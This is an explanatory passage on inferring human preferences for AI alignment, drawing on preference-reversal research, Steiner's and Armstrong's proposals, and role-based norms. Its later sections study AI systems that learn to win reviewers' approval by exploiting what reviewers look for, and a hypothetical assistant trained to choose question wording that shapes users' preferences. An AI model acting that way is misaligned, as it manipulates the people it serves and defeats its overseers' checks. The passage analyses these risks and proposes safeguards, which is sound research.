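Under noisy rationality, a machine's estimate of the students' preferences would depend on the mix of questions they were asked. If it learned only from their choices, it would rate the two bets almost equally, with the safer one ahead by ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. If it learned only from their prices, treating the bet with the higher price as the preferred one, it would put the riskier bet ahead by ln(0.884/0.116) = 2.0. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, it would put the riskier bet ahead by 0.8.

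Adding a parameter for the effect of the question wouldn't identify the person's true preference, just as adding one for temptation didn't in the cake example, because the answers don't show how much of the gap comes from error in the choices and how much from error in the prices. It also isn't clear that a true preference exists here, whereas the cake-eater was assumed to have one.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a test that shows more exactly where the disagreement comes from. The experimenter offers a sum of money between a person's two prices, such as $5 to the person who priced the bets at $3.90 and $7.50. If they would rather have $5 than the riskier bet, they priced that bet above what they would accept in a choice. Overpricing of the riskier bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of reversals, and only 10 percent came from preferences that run in a circle.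 Slovic warns that "overpriced" here means only too high compared with the person's choices, and doesn't imply that the choices are correct.

Asking people to choose also biases their answers, because they tend to favour the option that is better on whatever seems most important. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and their figures implied that only 4 percent would have picked that programme. A government following public opinion would fund a different programme depending on which survey it ran.

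### Are preferences found or made?

Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, and borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate this. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this account, people facing an unfamiliar decision anchor on a number, look for a good reason or ignore what the options have in common, rather than consult a master list of preferences. The form of the question affects which of these they do.

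Slovic's claim that people form preferences as they answer is about decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a career or a surgical treatment. Most people already know that they would rather keep their savings than lose them. Even the gambling answers showed a good deal of consistency, since students who chose the riskier bet nearly always priced it higher as well.

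Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon interprets the shifts as preferences constructed for the decision at hand, but someone who believes in stable preferences could cite the return to baseline as evidence. Under either reading, an answer someone gives a machine in the middle of a hard decision may be a poor guide to their next decision.

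Some methods of asking are better than others, even if none is neutral. Cox and Grether found fewer reversals with choices than with prices. Slovic recommends breaking a complex value into its parts, asking about each, and combining the answers using a rule that the person can inspect. He compares the people who run such surveys to architects rather than archaeologists. On this view, a good method produces a result that the person can defend afterwards.

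The interviews that followed the 14-student experiment show how hard it is to help someone settle on a preference without steering them. The interviewer spoke to 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how they could lose money, and two refused to change. The nine who changed became more consistent, but the interviewer had pressed them with increasingly directive comments and so partly shaped their final preferences.

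### Learning how people want to be modelled

The AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that the difficulty extends to all human values. People are physical systems with no reward function inside them. To infer one, a machine has to decide which physical system counts as the person, how to interpret the person's behaviour, what to do when they say different things at different times, and how to extend the result to new situations. Several sets of decisions may be reasonable, and they can lead the machine to infer different values.

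Researchers usually explain over-optimisation by comparing a proxy with what the person truly wants. Steiner would instead compare different sets of inferred values with each other. In familiar situations, reasonable models of the person mostly agree, so the comparison makes little difference. Under strong optimisation they disagree, and Steiner doesn't think there is a hidden correct answer in those situations. He wants a machine to be cautious about creating them.

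The machine must also learn people's meta-preferences, Steiner's term for how they want it to model them. In the gambling case, it would ask the students which answer should count. One student told the interviewer that he used different models for choosing and for pricing, thought both were sound enough for betting, and wouldn't change them. A machine that respected this would use his choices when picking a bet for him and his prices when selling one, while protecting him from anyone who tried to profit from the difference.

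The proposal is circular, as Steiner accepts, because a machine needs some way of interpreting people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. One reader objected that his points show only that good values are hard to infer, not that there are none to find. The objection is logically fair but gives a designer little help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already implies that behaviour won't identify the right values without further assumptions, even if such values exist.

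Armstrong has also proposed a research programme for building a usable answer. It starts from partial preferences, the limited comparisons that people make in their own heads with everything else held equal. A person might prefer a surer win to a less sure one, and a larger prize to a smaller one. The machine weights these judgements, uses the person's meta-preferences to settle conflicts, and combines everything into a single reward function. For the two bets, the judgements conflict, and a wish not to be drained of money would count in favour of any weighting that ranks the bets the same way every time.

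That wish would rule out inconsistency but wouldn't determine which bet should come first. Armstrong is willing to let designers fill such gaps with something that seems good to them. He wants the result to be a reward function because a machine that maximises one has no reason to revise its own goals. Steiner agrees that preferences are underdetermined but is less eager to build imperfect models with today's tools, and puts more hope in new methods that could learn how to model people.

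### Asking about distant cases

In an online discussion of value learning, one participant proposed a simpler approach. The machine would list every reasonable way to generalise from the information it has about people's values, invent cases where these generalisations give different answers, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations remained. This is active learning, and the participant compared it to learning what people value in a foreign country.

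Another participant doubted that people could answer, saying that when asked about situations far from ordinary life, they contradict themselves, protect their self-image and struggle to compare complicated outcomes. As the machine settles the easy questions, the ones it is still uncertain about become harder for people too, and it may treat a person's confident guess as strong evidence. The first participant replied that this is the usual problem of applying what one has learned to new cases, and that if people's answers can't be trusted, neither can their ability to build the machine.

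The bets give the doubter some support. A machine unsure whether someone cares more about the odds or the prize would ask them to compare a likely small win with an unlikely large one, because the candidate preferences differ most on such pairs. Those are also the pairs on which people reverse their preferences. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with 49 pairs, 40 of 66 people reversed on the worst pair, in which the riskier bet had a much larger prize and a much larger loss. The information-gain formula avoids hard questions only if the model predicts that people will find them hard. A model with one fixed value per bet doesn't predict this, so the machine should also check whether the answer stays the same when the question is asked in a different form.

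### Doing without models of people

If models of people are hard to get right, a designer might try to do without them. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in 2019. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge it, such as approving a design that looks good. Models of people capture these procedures, so a system that optimises against such a model may learn to win approval rather than produce what people would want on reflection.

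Their example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Suppose half of its candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones. An approved design is then good 90 percent of the time. But if the system has information about what reviewers look for, and reviewers approve 80 percent of its bad designs, an approved design is good only 53 percent of the time. The review has lost most of its value because it is no longer independent of the system whose designs it checks. Evaluators misled by trained language models had the same problem.

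Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors, because a reversed sign is more dangerous in a goal about human welfare than in one about puzzles. A system with a detailed model of human psychology could use it to manipulate people. If the system represents people's values accurately, an outsider could exploit those values to make threats. A detailed enough simulation of a person might also suffer.

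Kumar and Garrabrant concede that building systems without models of people has major drawbacks. It is unclear how to specify a useful task in a complex domain without referring to what people want, or how people would use a machine that proves theorems to bring about a better future. Even a transport problem contains information about passengers. Designs that model people may also perform better, which would give developers a reason to prefer them. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore ask for more research on avoiding such models, and don't claim that this approach should replace all others. It is mostly unavailable for assistants built on language models, because they learn from text that people wrote. It remains an option for narrower systems, such as one that designs materials to a fixed specification.

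### Questions that influence the answer

If the form of a question can change the preference, a system that chooses its questions can choose which preference it gets. Suppose an assistant helps people pick between two savings plans that resemble the two bets. It scores a success whenever it delivers the plan the person said they preferred. It can deliver the riskier plan 95 percent of the time but the safer plan only 60 percent of the time, because the safer plan is often full. If people answer like the students, the assistant's success rate depends on how it asks.

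Asking for a choice: 0.51 × 0.60 + 0.49 × 0.95 = 77 percent

Asking for prices: 0.12 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.95 = 91 percent

Training on this score would teach the assistant to ask for prices. It wouldn't need to lie or represent the effect as manipulation. The people would get what they said they wanted, so a satisfaction survey might not reveal a problem.

The calculations of the value of information in earlier sections treat an answer as evidence about a value that the question doesn't change. The proof that an uncertain robot never loses by consulting its owner relies on the same assumption. If the question can change U, the robot may gain by its own measure while the owner ends up with a preference they would not have wanted to acquire.

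In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, formalized this problem. In their model, a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, and the machine's actions can affect the change. Methods that assume fixed preferences can then reward the machine for influence that the person wouldn't want. Carroll's team compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Each either permitted some undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious to be useful.

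The savings plans show why a good definition is hard to find. The assistant can't always serve the preference people had before it asked, because they may not have had one. If it has to serve the preference they have afterwards, it gains by choosing the question that shapes that preference. A rule against changing anyone's mind would stop it from explaining the odds, which might be the most helpful thing it could do.

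A designer can still make this kind of influence harder. Someone other than the assistant could choose the wording, or a program could pick it at random, so that training can't select the wording that benefits the assistant. The assistant could ask the person both questions, point out any conflict, and wait before doing anything irreversible. Simon's results suggest that some shifts may fade within 15 minutes.

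Doctors have a similar problem. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't claim to be only supplying facts. MacLean wants doctors to accept that they are helping to construct the preference, and to do so consciously and without domination, though he offers no simple rules for doing this.

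### Norms and roles instead of preferences

Some researchers respond by proposing a target other than preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A standard for a savings adviser might require it to state the odds, ask its questions in more than one form and disclose which plans are full. The adviser could meet that standard without anyone determining which plan the client truly prefers.

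This deals well with the assistant that profits from asking for prices, because the standard forbids the method whatever the client says afterwards. It helps less with the client's decision, because an adviser's role normally includes finding out what the client wants, which still requires asking and interpreting the answer. The wording of the proposals will also affect the negotiators' own preferences about the standards. But they can argue about the wording in public and revise standards that turn out badly, while a client may never learn that another question would have produced a different answer.
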